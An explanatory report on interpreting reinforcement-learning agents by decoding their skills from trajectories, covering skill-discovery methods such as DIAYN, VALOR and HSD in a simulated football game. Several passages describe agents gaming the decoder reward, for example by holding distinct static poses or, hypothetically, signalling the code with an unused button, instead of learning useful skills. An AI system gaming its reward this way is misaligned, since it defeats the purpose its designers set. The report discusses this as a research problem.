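# Decoding learned behaviours from trajectories as a way to interpret multi-agent policies

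## What does it mean to decode an agent's behaviour?

Decoding an agent's behaviour means working out, from a recording of what the agent did, which of several behaviours it was carrying out. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error. It has attracted most interest for teams of such programs, whose behaviour people find hard to follow. Some researchers go further and define an agent as interpretable if a classifier (a program that sorts examples into categories) can identify from the recording alone which skill the agent was using.

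### Agents, policies and trajectories

In this field, an agent is a program that repeatedly receives information about its surroundings, called an observation, and picks an action. A simulated footballer might observe the positions and speeds of the other players and which side has the ball, and its actions might be to move, pass or shoot. It occasionally receives a numerical reward, such as +1 when its side scores and −1 when the other side does. One run of the game from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of the episode's rewards, often with later rewards counting for a little less than earlier ones. Training gradually changes the agent to raise its average return, without anyone showing it how to play.

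Training produces a policy, the learned rule by which the agent turns observations into actions. A trajectory is a record of what happened when the agent followed that rule. It consists of a sequence of observations or states, sometimes with the actions included. The policy also covers situations that the agent could meet but that don't appear in the trajectory, and in a game that involves chance, the same policy can produce different trajectories. Decoding behaviour means inferring something about the policy from the trajectories.

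Decoding an agent's behaviour is more complicated when the agent is part of a team. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes the standard model of a cooperative team, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). At every step, all the agents act at once, each based on its own local observations, and the team receives one joint reward. No agent sees the full state. Because a single observation may leave out something important, an agent generally does better if it remembers earlier ones, so its policy maps its whole history of observations and actions to its next action.

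The number of possible histories grows quickly with the length of an episode. Suppose two agents each have two actions and two possible observations, and an episode lasts five steps. By Amato's way of counting, each agent can face 31 different histories. That gives about 2.1 billion ways to fix one action for every history, and about 4.6 billion billion ways for the pair. A real game is vastly larger, and a neural network stores its policy as numerical weights rather than a readable table, which is why studying what the agents do is appealing.

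What one agent does also depends on the others. Amato describes a case in which two agents do best when their actions match. Both matches are equally good, and neither agent can tell from its own estimates which of its two actions to take. Whether an action was sensible depends on what the partner did. Training makes this harder to judge because all the agents learn at once, so a habit that suited a teammate's earlier policy may not suit its current one.

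### Why reward curves are not enough

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), the usual way to check on a team in training is to plot its return over time. *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL* (Khlifi, Singh and colleagues, 2023) accepts this as a reasonable way to see whether agents are learning good policies, but argues that returns alone can obscure what the agents are doing. A joint reward also doesn't show which agents earned it. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) gave the name "lazy agent" to a problem found when training teams on a joint reward, in which one agent does the useful work and another learns to do very little.

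In *Beyond Rewards*, Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) placed three agents at the centre of a field with three equally distant hills and rewarded each agent for reaching any hill. They ran the training 50 times and picked out two runs with similar final returns. One agent behaved the same way in both runs, but the other two did not. Because the hills were interchangeable by design, the example shows that similar returns can accompany different behaviour, but not how often this happens. The variation may not be confined to this toy problem. According to the 2023 thesis *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, a team's joint behaviour can vary drastically with conditions in the environment, or even with the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts a training run.

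Reward can also move in a misleading direction. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The agents went through six strategies. At first they just ran and chased. After about 25 million episodes the hiders began to build shelters out of boxes. Later the seekers learned to use ramps to get in, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps far away. After 380 million episodes the seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it to the shelter, and the hiders responded by locking every box before they built. The hiders' reward kept falling after they learned this new skill, probably because teams of one or two hiders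 often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. Because hide-and-seek is a contest, each side's reward also partly tracks its opponents' progress.

A high return, even on a purely cooperative task, is unreliable evidence that agents remember and coordinate. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained teams on 37 widely used tasks, most of which researchers regard as tests of memory and coordination under limited information. They compared agents that had a memory with agents that could only react to the current observation. Memory significantly raised returns in 16 tasks. In the other 21, agents without memory did about as well, as far as the test could show. Yet in all 37 tasks, actions depended to some degree on past observations, so agents were tracking the past even where this did not detectably raise their returns. These results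 are for two common training algorithms, and others might give different results.

Researchers can study agents' behaviour by measuring what they do. Baker and colleagues tracked strategies in hide-and-seek by measuring how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. Khlifi and colleagues counted how often agents chose each action in a simulated warehouse, and found that the successful teams made heavy use of one action that the failing teams had perhaps never learned to exploit. This gave them a new hypothesis about the failure, which other researchers had attributed to rare rewards. In both studies, a person needed some idea of what to measure. A classifier that names behaviours from recordings would do part of that work.

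### A footballer and a classifier

A simulated footballer's policy might take one extra input, a code that is either 0 or 1. When the code is 0, the player drops back towards its own goal and closes in on opponents, and when it is 1, the player runs for the far goal and looks for a shot. Most people who have watched football could tell which code was active from a few seconds of the player's movement, without seeing the code. A classifier could learn to do the same, given enough trajectories labelled with the correct code.

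The extra input is the skill variable, usually written *z*. A skill is the policy's behaviour while *z* is fixed at one code, so this player has two skills. The classifier is the skill decoder, which takes a trajectory, written *τ*, and returns a probability for each code, *p(z | τ)*. After a few steps of steady retreat, it might return 0.95 for code 0 and 0.05 for code 1. If the player moved in the same way under both codes and used them equally often, the decoder could do no better than chance. The decoder identifies a skill only by its code number, and a person adds the label "defending".

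This player is a simplified version of the football defender that Yang, Borovikov and Zha (2020) use to motivate their method in *Hierarchical Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Skill Discovery*. They reason that a defender moves towards opponents in a consistent way that depends mainly on what the defender itself can see, and only weakly on distant players. The skill should therefore be recoverable from the defender's own trajectory. On this basis, they define interpretability as "the decodability of a latent skill" from an agent's behaviour, where "latent" means that the skill variable is hidden from an observer.

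They add that an interpretable policy produces events and actions "in a consistent or distinguishable manner". Successful decoding needs both properties, because behaviour must be regular enough under any one code and different enough between codes. A footballer who always retreats, whatever the code, is perfectly consistent, but no decoder could recover the code from those movements.

The definition suits the agents that Yang and colleagues had in mind. Each agent in their system, which they tested in a simulated team sport, has a high-level policy that chooses a code and a low-level policy that carries it out in single actions. Training rewards the low-level policy partly for being easy to decode. An ordinary policy, which goes straight from observation to action, has no such code to recover, and they call it a black box. They also saw a practical use for the code, since it is an input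 that a person can set by hand. For example, a video game could switch a computer-controlled teammate to attack when the human player attacks.

The defender may not be typical. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) starts from the opposite case, the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, where the behaviour a skill produces depends on the partner as well as the agent.

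### Three things that researchers call decoding

Recovering a skill variable, as in the football example, is convenient because a correct answer exists. The training system supplies the code and can store each trajectory with the code that produced it, so anyone can count how often the decoder is right. Supplying the code also lets designers train the agents to be decodable, so the agents' readability is partly a result of design.

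Most trained agents have no skill variable, but their behaviour can still be decoded post hoc. Researchers record the agents, group the recordings with a program, and check whether the groups match the categories that human observers would use. Omidshafiei and colleagues grouped trajectories by similarity without access to the agents' rewards or networks. For hide-and-seek, the groups closely matched the labels that human experts had given to the different stages of training. The standard of correctness here is human judgement, which may be coarse or disputed, but nobody had to alter the agents to make them easier to interpret.

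Decoding also covers work that looks inside the network. A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations, the numbers passed between its layers, and predicts whether some concept is present. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suggest training probes on each agent of a team to follow how capabilities appear and disappear during learning. They call interpretability "anecdotal" in multi-agent deep reinforcement learning. They favour methods that work on finished networks, because designs with interpretability built in often cope badly with large and complex systems. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into features that often correspond to concepts people recognise. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses them to study how language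 models change as they train on Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, where rewards and other metrics often don't show differences in strategy.

Decoding behaviour, as this report uses the term, means recovering either skill variables or human labels from trajectories. It requires only a recording, so it cannot recover anything that leaves no trace there. Probing requires access to the network and provides evidence about the network itself, which may include information that the agent has but never acts on.

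### Three questions about a decodable skill

Suppose a decoder identifies the footballer's code correctly nine times out of ten. The policy is then highly interpretable by Yang and colleagues' definition. In everyday use, "interpretable" means more than that and covers at least three separate questions.

Whether a classifier can tell the skills apart is a statistical question, answered by comparing its score with what guessing would achieve. Guessing is right half the time with two equally used codes and a quarter of the time with four.

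A person recognises a decoded behaviour if, after watching the player under code 0, they can say what it is doing in words another viewer would accept, and can pick out the same behaviour when it comes up again.

A label could help predict what the agents do or explain why they do it. A coach who learns that code 0 is active might want to know where the player will go next, including in situations not in the recordings. The coach might also ask whether the code made the player retreat, or whether the player would have retreated anyway because the other side had the ball.

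The same team of agents can earn a yes to one of these questions and a no to another.

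## How are agents trained so that a classifier can name their skill?

The footballer example was designed so that the two skills were easy to tell apart. A real policy starts out random, and at first its behaviour hardly depends on the skill variable. The usual remedy is to train the policy and the skill decoder together, and to reward the policy when the decoder identifies the skill correctly. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (VIC; Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) introduced this method for a single agent. Two methods from 2018, DIAYN and VALOR, changed the decoder's input, which also changed the kind of skill the agent learns.

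### The training loop

Achiam, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms*, set out a template that covers all three methods. One round goes roughly as follows:

1. The program draws a code *z* at random at the start of an episode, usually with equal chances for every code.
2. The policy receives *z* as an extra input and acts until the episode ends, while *z* stays the same. The program stores the pair (*z*, *τ*).
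3. The decoder trains on a batch of these pairs, which raises the probability it gives to the code that really produced each trajectory.
4. The policy receives a reward that is high when the decoder gives the true code a high probability. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then adjust the policy to earn more of it.
5. The next round starts with the updated policy and decoder.

The reward in step 4 is an intrinsic reward, which means that it depends on the agent's own behaviour and not on a task. Its common form is

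*r* = log₂ *q(z | τ)* − log₂ *p(z)*

Here *q(z | τ)* is the decoder's probability for the true code (*q* marks it as an estimate), and *p(z)* is the probability of drawing that code. The footballer has two equally likely codes, so the second term adds one bit. If the decoder gives the true code a probability of 0.95, the player's reward is 0.93. At 0.5, which is no better than guessing, the reward is zero, and at 0.05 it is −3.3. The reward doesn't depend on goals or passes, so the loop also runs in a simulator that has no task.

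*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced DIAYN, explains why the reward keeps the second term even when all codes are equally likely and *p(z)* is constant. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the first term alone would be a penalty at every step, and the agent would learn to end the episode as soon as possible. With the second term included, the reward is positive whenever the decoder gives the agent's actual code a higher probability than chance.

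The program chooses *z* itself, so people don't have to label the classifier's training examples, as they normally would. Most of the computation goes into running the episodes.

A free label of this kind has no meaning at the start. Suppose the untrained footballer happens to drift slightly towards the far goal under code 1. The decoder learns to give code 1 a slightly higher probability when this drift occurs. The footballer is then rewarded for moving forward under code 1 and for staying back under code 0, so the difference grows. In another run, the codes might end up the other way round, or stand for something unrelated to attack and defence.

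Eysenbach and colleagues describe training as a cooperative game between the policy and the decoder. The policy gets more reward when its behaviour is easy to decode, and the decoder learns to decode that behaviour better. Cooperation avoids many of the instabilities that often arise when two networks are trained against each other. However, Gregor and colleagues found that the reward was noisy and kept shifting as the decoder learned. Their method worked in small grid worlds with simple linear functions but failed with neural networks until they fixed the reward for a while as the policy learned, then fixed the policy while they updated the reward.

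### What the decoder's score guarantees

Averaged over many episodes, the reward has an exact meaning in information theory. The entropy of the skill variable, *H(Z)*, is the uncertainty about the code before anyone looks at the trajectory:

*H(Z)* = −Σ *p(z)* log₂ *p(z)*

Four equally likely codes give 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to pick out one of four. Some uncertainty, *H(Z | τ)*, may remain after someone has studied the trajectory. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

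*I(Z; τ)* = *H(Z)* − *H(Z | τ)*

If the code can be identified from every trajectory, the mutual information is the full 2 bits. If the player moves in the same way whatever the code, it is zero. The mutual information also equals *H(τ)* − *H(τ | Z)*, which is large when trajectories vary a lot overall but little under any one code. Yang and colleagues' definition of an interpretable policy requires these two properties, distinguishability and consistency.

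Calculating *H(Z | τ)* exactly would require *p(z | τ)*, the true probability of each code given the trajectory. That in turn depends on how likely the policy was to produce this trajectory under every code, in an environment whose workings may be unknown. The decoder offers a way round. Start from the definition:

*I(Z; τ)* = *H(Z)* + E[log₂ *p(z | τ)*]

E stands for the average over codes and the trajectories they produce. Multiplying and dividing by *q(z | τ)* inside the logarithm splits the last term in two:

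*I(Z; τ)* = *H(Z)* + E[log₂ *q(z | τ)*] + E[log₂ (*p(z | τ)* / *q(z | τ)*)]

The final term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the decoder is exactly right about the probabilities. Leaving it out therefore gives a lower bound:

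*I(Z; τ)* ≥ *H(Z)* + E[log₂ *q(z | τ)*]

Gregor and colleagues derived this bound for the final state of a trajectory. They built on *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which dealt with the information that a sequence of actions carries about the state it leads to. The right-hand side equals the policy's average reward, since −log₂ *p(z)* averages to *H(Z)*. Both networks can therefore be trained to raise the same bound. When the policy is fixed, so is the mutual information, and training the decoder can only bring the bound closer to it. Training the policy with the decoder fixed also raises the bound.

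If four skills are equally likely and the decoder always gives the true one a probability of 0.86, the mutual information is at least 2 − 0.22 = 1.78 bits, because the base-2 logarithm of 0.86 is about −0.22. This bound alone doesn't show whether the mutual information is higher. It could be the full 2 bits if each trajectory identifies its skill with certainty and the decoder's probabilities are too low, which leaves a gap of 0.22 bits. If the skills overlap a little and 0.86 is the correct probability, there is no gap.

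With 64 skills, *H(Z)* is 6 bits, and the same 0.86 gives a lower bound of 5.78 bits. That is equivalent to about 55 perfectly distinct skills, while the earlier result of 1.78 bits is equivalent to about 3.4. Gregor and colleagues likewise interpret their reward as the logarithm of the number of different things the agent can do.

The bound depends on the decoder's confidence as well as its accuracy. Suppose that a decoder for four skills assigns the true code a probability of 0.99 in nine cases out of ten and 0.01 in the tenth. It names the right code 90% of the time, but the bound is only about 1.32 bits because confident mistakes lower it sharply. The bound also applies to the average over all the trajectories the policy might produce, so an unbiased estimate needs trajectories that the decoder did not train on.

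The bits also don't measure how large a difference is. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that a slight difference in states is enough to make two skills distinguishable. If the decoder received the angle of the head, a player who always held its head a degree further to the left under code 1 could earn the maximum reward.

### What the decoder reads

In VIC, the decoder takes the state in which a skill ends and, in the general form, the starting state too. Gregor and colleagues tested this on a grid where the agent could move in four directions or stay put, and each step had a one-in-five chance of being followed by a random push. After training, each of the 30 codes took the agent to its own small patch of the grid. Because this decoder uses only the destination, the reward does not distinguish between two codes that lead to the same square by different routes.

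VIC can also learn how often to use each code, which can help when several codes lead to the same place. If one of three codes leads to place A and the other two lead to place B, using all three equally often yields 0.92 bits, while using the first code half the time yields a full bit. But when Eysenbach and colleagues ran VIC on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it chose the codes that were already distinct more and more often. Only those codes got any practice, and VIC was soon using only a handful of them. DIAYN keeps the probabilities equal throughout training.

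DIAYN's decoder classifies each state separately, so the agent receives a reward at every step. Achiam and colleagues compared all three methods and found that DIAYN learned faster, which they attributed to the more frequent reward. The decoder doesn't receive actions because, Eysenbach and colleagues argue, an outside observer can't see an action that changes nothing. For example, if a robot arm grips a cup without moving it, an observer can't tell how hard the arm is squeezing. DIAYN also rewards the policy for acting as randomly as it can within each skill. To stay recognisable despite this randomness, skills have to visit states that are far apart.

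On a simple grid with two codes, the best solution is for each skill to wander over its own half, so that any single state is enough to identify the code with certainty. Skills can still overlap in some states. In one test, the agent started in a narrow corridor that led to a large room. Because it was maximising its total reward over the episode, all the skills passed through the corridor, where they earned little reward, and separated once they reached the room.

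A per-state decoder can still identify the skill behind a whole trajectory by multiplying each skill's probabilities across the states. Eysenbach and colleagues used this method to find the skill most likely to have produced a recording of an expert's states, then ran that skill to imitate the expert. This worked for three of four half-cheetah movements and failed for a handstand. The method always returns a skill, even if none fits, and shuffling the recording would not change the result because multiplication ignores order.

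A decoder that reads one position at a time can't distinguish some behaviours. A footballer who runs clockwise round the centre circle passes through the same positions as one who runs anticlockwise, so the decoder can't tell them apart unless the state also includes the direction of movement. Achiam and colleagues proposed VALOR, which decodes the trajectory as a whole, because they wanted to encourage skills such as "move in a circle" rather than skills that amount to reaching a particular place. Its decoder is a recurrent network that reads the sequence forwards and backwards, so that the beginning and the end carry equal weight.

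Achiam and colleagues gave VALOR's decoder the whole trajectory but withheld much of its content, including all the actions. If the decoder could read the actions, an agent might signal the code through them and ignore the environment. For instance, a footballer could tap an unused button on the first step whenever the code was 1, and then play identically under both codes. The decoder would identify the code perfectly even though the skills were worthless.

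The decoder also uses only 11 observations, equally spaced through the episode. For the simulated walking robots, whose training episodes lasted 250 steps, that is one observation every 25 steps. This saves computation and stops the agent from hiding the code in a rapid jitter. The decoder receives the differences between these observations, not the observations themselves. An agent that stands still produces differences of zero in any pose, so it can't earn a reward by striking a different pose for each code. However, the differences don't show where things happened. Two defenders standing still at opposite ends of the pitch would look the same to the decoder, although the difference would matter to a coach.

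Later experiments support the worry about poses. Božić, Tadić and Nikolić (2022), in *Intrinsically motivated option learning*, trained DIAYN with 50 codes on the half-cheetah. The decoder's error suggested that the agent had solved its problem, but its skills were static poses, some of them on its back. This outcome isn't inevitable, since the original DIAYN paper reported running and flips on the same robot. DIAYN also produced varied movement on a one-legged hopper. Božić and colleagues point out that a fall ends the hopper's episode, so it can't collect rewards by lying in distinctive positions.

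Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested the decoder's input more directly in *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with 100 codes, varied what the decoder received, and measured coverage, the share of possible speeds, turning rates and tilts that the skills together reached.

| What the decoder received | Coverage |
|---|---|
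| Speed and turning rate | 42.9% |
| Speed, turning rate and tilt | 49.6% |
| All of these plus joint positions and joint speeds | 22.2% |
| Three decoders: one for speed and turning rate, one for tilt, one for the joints | 58.7% |

The single decoder that received the most information gave the worst coverage. Its reward rose fastest, but in most of its skills the agent stood still in different poses. An agent can easily make 100 codes distinguishable through its joint angles without going anywhere. Splitting the input among three decoders removed this shortcut, because a distinctive pose then let only some of them identify the skill. The coverage figure leaves out joint positions, so varied poses add little to it, but Cui and colleagues' description of the skills supports the same conclusion.

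In all of these cases, the designer decides in advance which differences count. Eysenbach and colleagues showed that when the decoder received only the position of a simulated ant's centre of mass, the ant learned skills that moved it around, which helped on a navigation task. They described this restriction as a simple way to add supervision to an otherwise unsupervised method.

### Adding skills gradually

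Achiam and colleagues found that all three methods trained poorly with a large number of codes. Part of the trouble is that each code gets less practice. They used 1,000 episodes per round, which is about 500 for each of two codes but only 16 for each of 64. Their solution was a curriculum that starts with a small number of codes, *K*, and adds more once the decoder has mastered those:

*K* ← min(int(1.5*K* + 1), *K*max)

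Here "int" means rounding down, and *K*max is a ceiling that the designer sets. The rule applies whenever the decoder's average score corresponds to a probability of at least about 0.86 for the true code, a threshold that Achiam and colleagues call fairly arbitrary. Starting from two codes with a ceiling of 64, *K* would rise to 4, 7, 11, 17, 26, 40, 61 and then 64. Reaching the threshold implies that trajectories carry at least about 0.78 bits of information about the code when there are two codes, and 5.78 bits when there are 64. The decoder's score drops after each increase because it has not yet learned the new codes.

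On the half-cheetah, agents trained with the curriculum mastered 64 codes much faster than agents that faced all 64 from the start. The curriculum produced hundreds of skills that the decoder could distinguish for a simple point moving on a plane, but only 40 for a complex simulated toddler. It was unclear whether more codes meant more kinds of behaviour. Achiam and colleagues warn that the curriculum may just divide the same behaviours more finely, and that a more powerful decoder more easily overfits to differences too small to notice.

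The choice among the three decoders may matter less than the reasoning behind them suggests. In Achiam and colleagues' comparison, VIC, DIAYN and VALOR gave similar results on the walking robots, though DIAYN was somewhat more likely to learn to reach a fixed position and stay there. They used the same learning algorithm for all three. This made the comparison fairer, but it meant that DIAYN ran without the algorithm its inventors had chosen, and the robots moved less under its skills than in the original DIAYN paper. Achiam and colleagues caution against treating the results as definitive.

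### Which parts are still in use

Later work has kept this training loop but changed most of the details. Lintunen (2025) writes in *VendiRL* that most methods for learning skills through mutual information still use a lower bound of this kind, with the policy and a learned decoder in a cooperative game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general account of the field, explains skill discovery through DIAYN's version of the bound. Cui and colleagues followed the 2018 method closely, using equally likely codes and the reward log *q* − log *p*, and ran the resulting skills on a real robot.

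*Divide, Discover, Deploy* (Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) uses DIAYN's reward for some parts of a four-legged robot's behaviour, such as how fast it turns. The decoder for each part receives only the measurements the designer assigned to it. Training also follows a curriculum much like VALOR's. Each skill code is a set of weights, and at first nearly all the weight falls on one component. Once the decoder's accuracy passes a threshold, training gradually introduces blends of components.

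Cathomen and colleagues dropped the older loop's practice of fixing the code for the whole episode. With a fixed code, their agents tended to keep using the first skill even when someone changed the code. The researchers suspect that the agent was inferring the skill from its own situation and staying where the reward was good. Drawing a new code several times per episode kept the agent responsive. This matters for anyone who hopes to control agents with the skill variable, since a decoder could name the skill correctly in every training episode even if the input had stopped having any effect halfway through.

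The main criticism of the 2018 methods has been that they explore badly. Gregor and colleagues had already noticed that agents tend to get a low reward for reaching a new state, because the decoder has not yet learned which code goes with it. Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *Explore, Discover and Learn*, calculated this effect for an ideal decoder. With *N* codes, the reward for a familiar state can be as high as log *N* (6 bits for 64 codes), while the reward for a new state is zero. In a maze, agents trained with the methods they tested mostly divided up the first room and rarely left it. *COLLIE* (2026) still describes mutual information between states and skills as the typical choice, but notes that it does not encourage exploration and can lead to static behaviour.

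One response has been to reward distance as well as distinctness. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) treats methods that maximise distance as a second family alongside those based on mutual information. The best-known distance-maximising method is METRA (2024), which learns a map of the environment in which distance reflects how many steps separate two states, and rewards the agent for moving across that map in the direction that *z* specifies. Cathomen and colleagues compared METRA and DIAYN on the same robot. On their measure of diversity, METRA scored higher for position (9.8 against 0.4) and DIAYN scored higher for turning (1.1 against 0.2). They concluded that METRA suits unbounded quantities, such as position, and DIAYN suits bounded ones.

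The two families may be more similar than they seem. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can a MISL Fly?* that mutual information and an extra term that encourages exploration can largely explain METRA's success. They used this analysis to build a simpler method, contrastive successor features, which performed about as well as METRA on six control tasks. It learns to score how well a movement matches its own *z* compared with other values of *z* drawn at random, which also gives a lower bound on mutual information. It has no classifier that outputs a probability for each code, so anyone who wanted probabilities for named skills would have to train a decoder separately.

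*UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to language models by putting a strategy number in the prompt and rewarding the model for giving answers that depended on it. They needed no learned decoder, because a language model supplies the probability of every word it writes, so they could calculate and compare how likely an answer was under each strategy number. The chance of getting at least one right answer in several attempts at school mathematics problems rose by about 3% for two models and fell for a third. *UpSkill* has no equivalent of VALOR's ban on reading actions, because the words are both the model's actions and the entire result.

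Most of this work trains the skills first and then trains a high-level policy to choose among them. The benefit of doing so varies. Achiam and colleagues found that pretrained VALOR skills did only as well in a maze as learning from scratch. In a navigation task, Cathomen and colleagues' robot reached its goal in about 80% of attempts with skills from METRA and DIAYN together, and in about 3% with skills from DIAYN alone. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) instead has its agent learn skills while it plays, so the choices it makes to do well in the game shape the experience from which the skills develop.

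## What did the method show in a simulated team sport?

Yang and colleagues' method, hierarchical learning with skill discovery (HSD), applies the training loop of the single-agent methods to a team game. It learns the skills and how to choose among them at the same time. Yang and colleagues argue that a team needs more from its skills than a lone agent does. A movement can be easy to recognise but useless to the team. A single agent can learn many skills in the hope that a few are useful, but in a team the number of skill combinations grows quickly. Three players with four skills each have 64 joint choices, and with eight skills each they have 512. Some skills, such as stealing the ball, also require other players to practise with.

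### Two policies for every player

Each player's high-level policy picks a code, and its low-level policy turns that code into individual actions. In the experiments, all the players chose codes at the same time and kept them for ten steps. A player who lost the ball just after choosing couldn't switch codes until the next choice. Players could also keep a code for longer by choosing it again. Yang and colleagues suggest basing the interval on knowledge of the sport, such as how long a player usually keeps the ball.

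The three players share one set of networks, which is standard when agents are interchangeable. Code 2 therefore selects the same low-level policy whichever player holds it. The players act differently only because they observe different things and hold different codes.

Both levels use Q-learning. A Q-value is an estimate of the total future reward from taking an action in a given situation and playing as well as possible afterwards. After each action, the program moves its estimate towards the reward just received plus the slightly discounted best Q-value in the next situation. Apart from occasional random choices during training, the policy takes the action with the highest Q-value. The high-level policy's actions are the codes.

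QMIX, a 2018 algorithm, trains the choice of codes. It uses what Amato calls centralised training for decentralised execution, the most common approach in multi-agent learning. Training can use any available information about the game, but during play each agent acts only on its own observations.

QMIX uses one network to estimate each player's Q-values for the codes. A second network, the mixer, uses the full state of the game to combine the values of the three chosen codes into one Q-value for the whole team. Training adjusts both networks so that the team's Q-value predicts the team reward. The mixer can combine the players' values in more complicated ways than the sum used by the older value-decomposition networks, as long as a rise in one player's value never lowers the team's.

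That restriction lets the players choose separately. If each player picks the code with the highest value for that player, the three choices together also have the highest team value that QMIX can find, so there is no need to compare all 64 combinations. But a player's ranking of the codes depends on its own observation and can't change with the code a teammate picks at the same moment. Two players that should do opposite things but receive identical observations would both pick the same code. In Yang and colleagues' game, each observation includes the positions of all the other players, so a player can learn to stay back when its teammates are further forward. Two players that choose complementary skills are therefore responding to everyone's positions rather than to each other's choices.

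At the lower level, each player learns Q-values for its single actions by independent Q-learning, which treats teammates as part of the environment. Yang and colleagues compare this to how human players can master skills outside team practice. The comparison is loose, because HSD's players do all their learning during matches.

### A reward for being useful and decodable

The high-level policy trains on the team reward alone. The low-level policy trains on a mixture:

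*R*_L = *α* · (team reward) + (1 − *α*) · *p(z | τ)*

Here *τ* is the player's trajectory over the ten steps for which it held the code *z*, and *p(z | τ)* is the probability the skill decoder gives that code. The player receives the decoder's reward once, on the last of the ten steps. The weight *α* sets the balance between the team reward and the decoder's reward. When *α* is 1, the decoder has no influence and both levels are trained towards the same goal. If *α* were 0, the low-level policy would not be rewarded for helping the team. Yang and colleagues wanted the team reward to make the skills useful and the decoder's reward to tie each code to predictable behaviour.

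The single-agent methods reward the logarithm of the decoder's probability, which makes their average reward a lower bound on mutual information. HSD rewards the probability itself, so its average reward is not that bound. The difference matters most when the decoder is confident and wrong. In the earlier example of four skills and a decoder that was confidently wrong one time in ten, the decoder gave the true code an average probability of 0.892, but the bound was only 1.32 bits. A decoder that always gave the true code a probability of exactly 0.892 would produce the same reward under HSD, but the bound would be 1.84 bits. A player trained with HSD therefore loses little reward if its behaviour is occasionally unrecognisable.

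The two networks also no longer improve the same quantity. HSD's decoder is trained as usual to minimise cross-entropy, which is equivalent to raising the average log probability, but the policy's reward leaves out the logarithm. This keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so one confident mistake can't outweigh the points for a goal. Yang and colleagues don't discuss the choice in these terms. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Skill Discovery* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), from a different group, returns to the logarithm. It states the usual bound and rewards players with log *q*, multiplied by a coefficient that the designer sets.

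HSD starts training with *α* at 1.0, so the players first learn whatever helps the team. The program tests the team at regular intervals and lowers *α* by 0.01 whenever the win rate passes 70%, until it reaches a minimum of 0.6 after 40 successful tests. Yang and colleagues reason that a high threshold suits a game with a lot of chance, because the players then face pressure to be decodable only after they have learned to do useful things.

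### The game and the decoder

Yang and colleagues tested HSD in the Simple Team Sports Simulator (STS2), which reproduces the general rules and movement of a team sport such as football without the fine detail. Chance affects both possession and goals. Three trained players faced three opponents that followed a hand-written script. A match ended when a team scored, or in a tie after 500 steps. Training lasted 50,000 matches, with 20 test matches after every 100.

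Each player had nine actions: move in one of four directions, shoot, pass to any of the three team members (passing to itself did nothing) or stand idle. The team received +1 for scoring, −1 for conceding, +0.1 for winning the ball and −0.1 for losing it. It also gained 0.001 for each step with possession and lost 0.001 for each step without it. Every player could observe the positions and speeds of all the others, so the experiment didn't test how well HSD works when players can observe only part of the game.

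Like VALOR's decoder, HSD's was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence in both directions. Both decoders used differences between thinned-out observations. HSD kept every second observation, so ten steps gave about five observations and four differences. Yang and colleagues removed everything about the other players, so the decoder had to rely on the player's own track to identify the code. They kept facts about the game, such as possession, which the decoder could also use.

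Once the program had stored 1,000 trajectories with their codes, it trained the decoder on them and then emptied the store. A full-length match of 500 steps produced 150 trajectories, 50 from each player, so about seven such matches were enough for one round of decoder training.

### What the four skills did

Yang and colleagues trained teams with four skills and with eight. For a team with four, they ran 100 test matches and counted the goals, shots, passes, steals and offensive rebounds (picking up the ball after a teammate's missed shot) that occurred while players held each code. They also recorded how often each code led to each action, where on the field players used that code, and which side had the ball at the time.

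| Code | What Yang and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| 0 | Players mostly moved up the field, towards the opponents' goal, to begin an attack |
| 1 | Players attempted the most shots, and moved left more than under the other codes |
| 2 | Players concentrated on steals and moved back towards their own goal more than under the other codes; the code was strongly associated with not having the ball |
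| 3 | Players scored the most goals |

The team reward encouraged the players to defend by penalising conceded goals and giving a small reward for winning the ball back, but no skill had its own reward. Code 2 became the defensive skill during training.

The order in which players used the skills was also easy to follow. In one match, two players switched from code 2 (defence) to code 3 (attack) at the same moment. In another, one player stayed back under code 2 while its teammates attacked under codes 1 and 3. All three players also used code 2 together for long stretches, and at least one player was using it at almost any moment. Yang and colleagues describe players grouping together to steal the ball, and one player waiting near the opponents' goal for a rebound while a teammate shot from a distance.

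These descriptions are more specific than a win rate, but some of the statistics behind them are weaker than they look because the event figures are totals for each code, not rates. A code that players hold for longer collects more events of every kind, so part of code 2's large number of steals may reflect how often and when players used it. Dividing the steals by the number of steps spent under each code would correct for how long players used it, but not for the situations in which they chose it.

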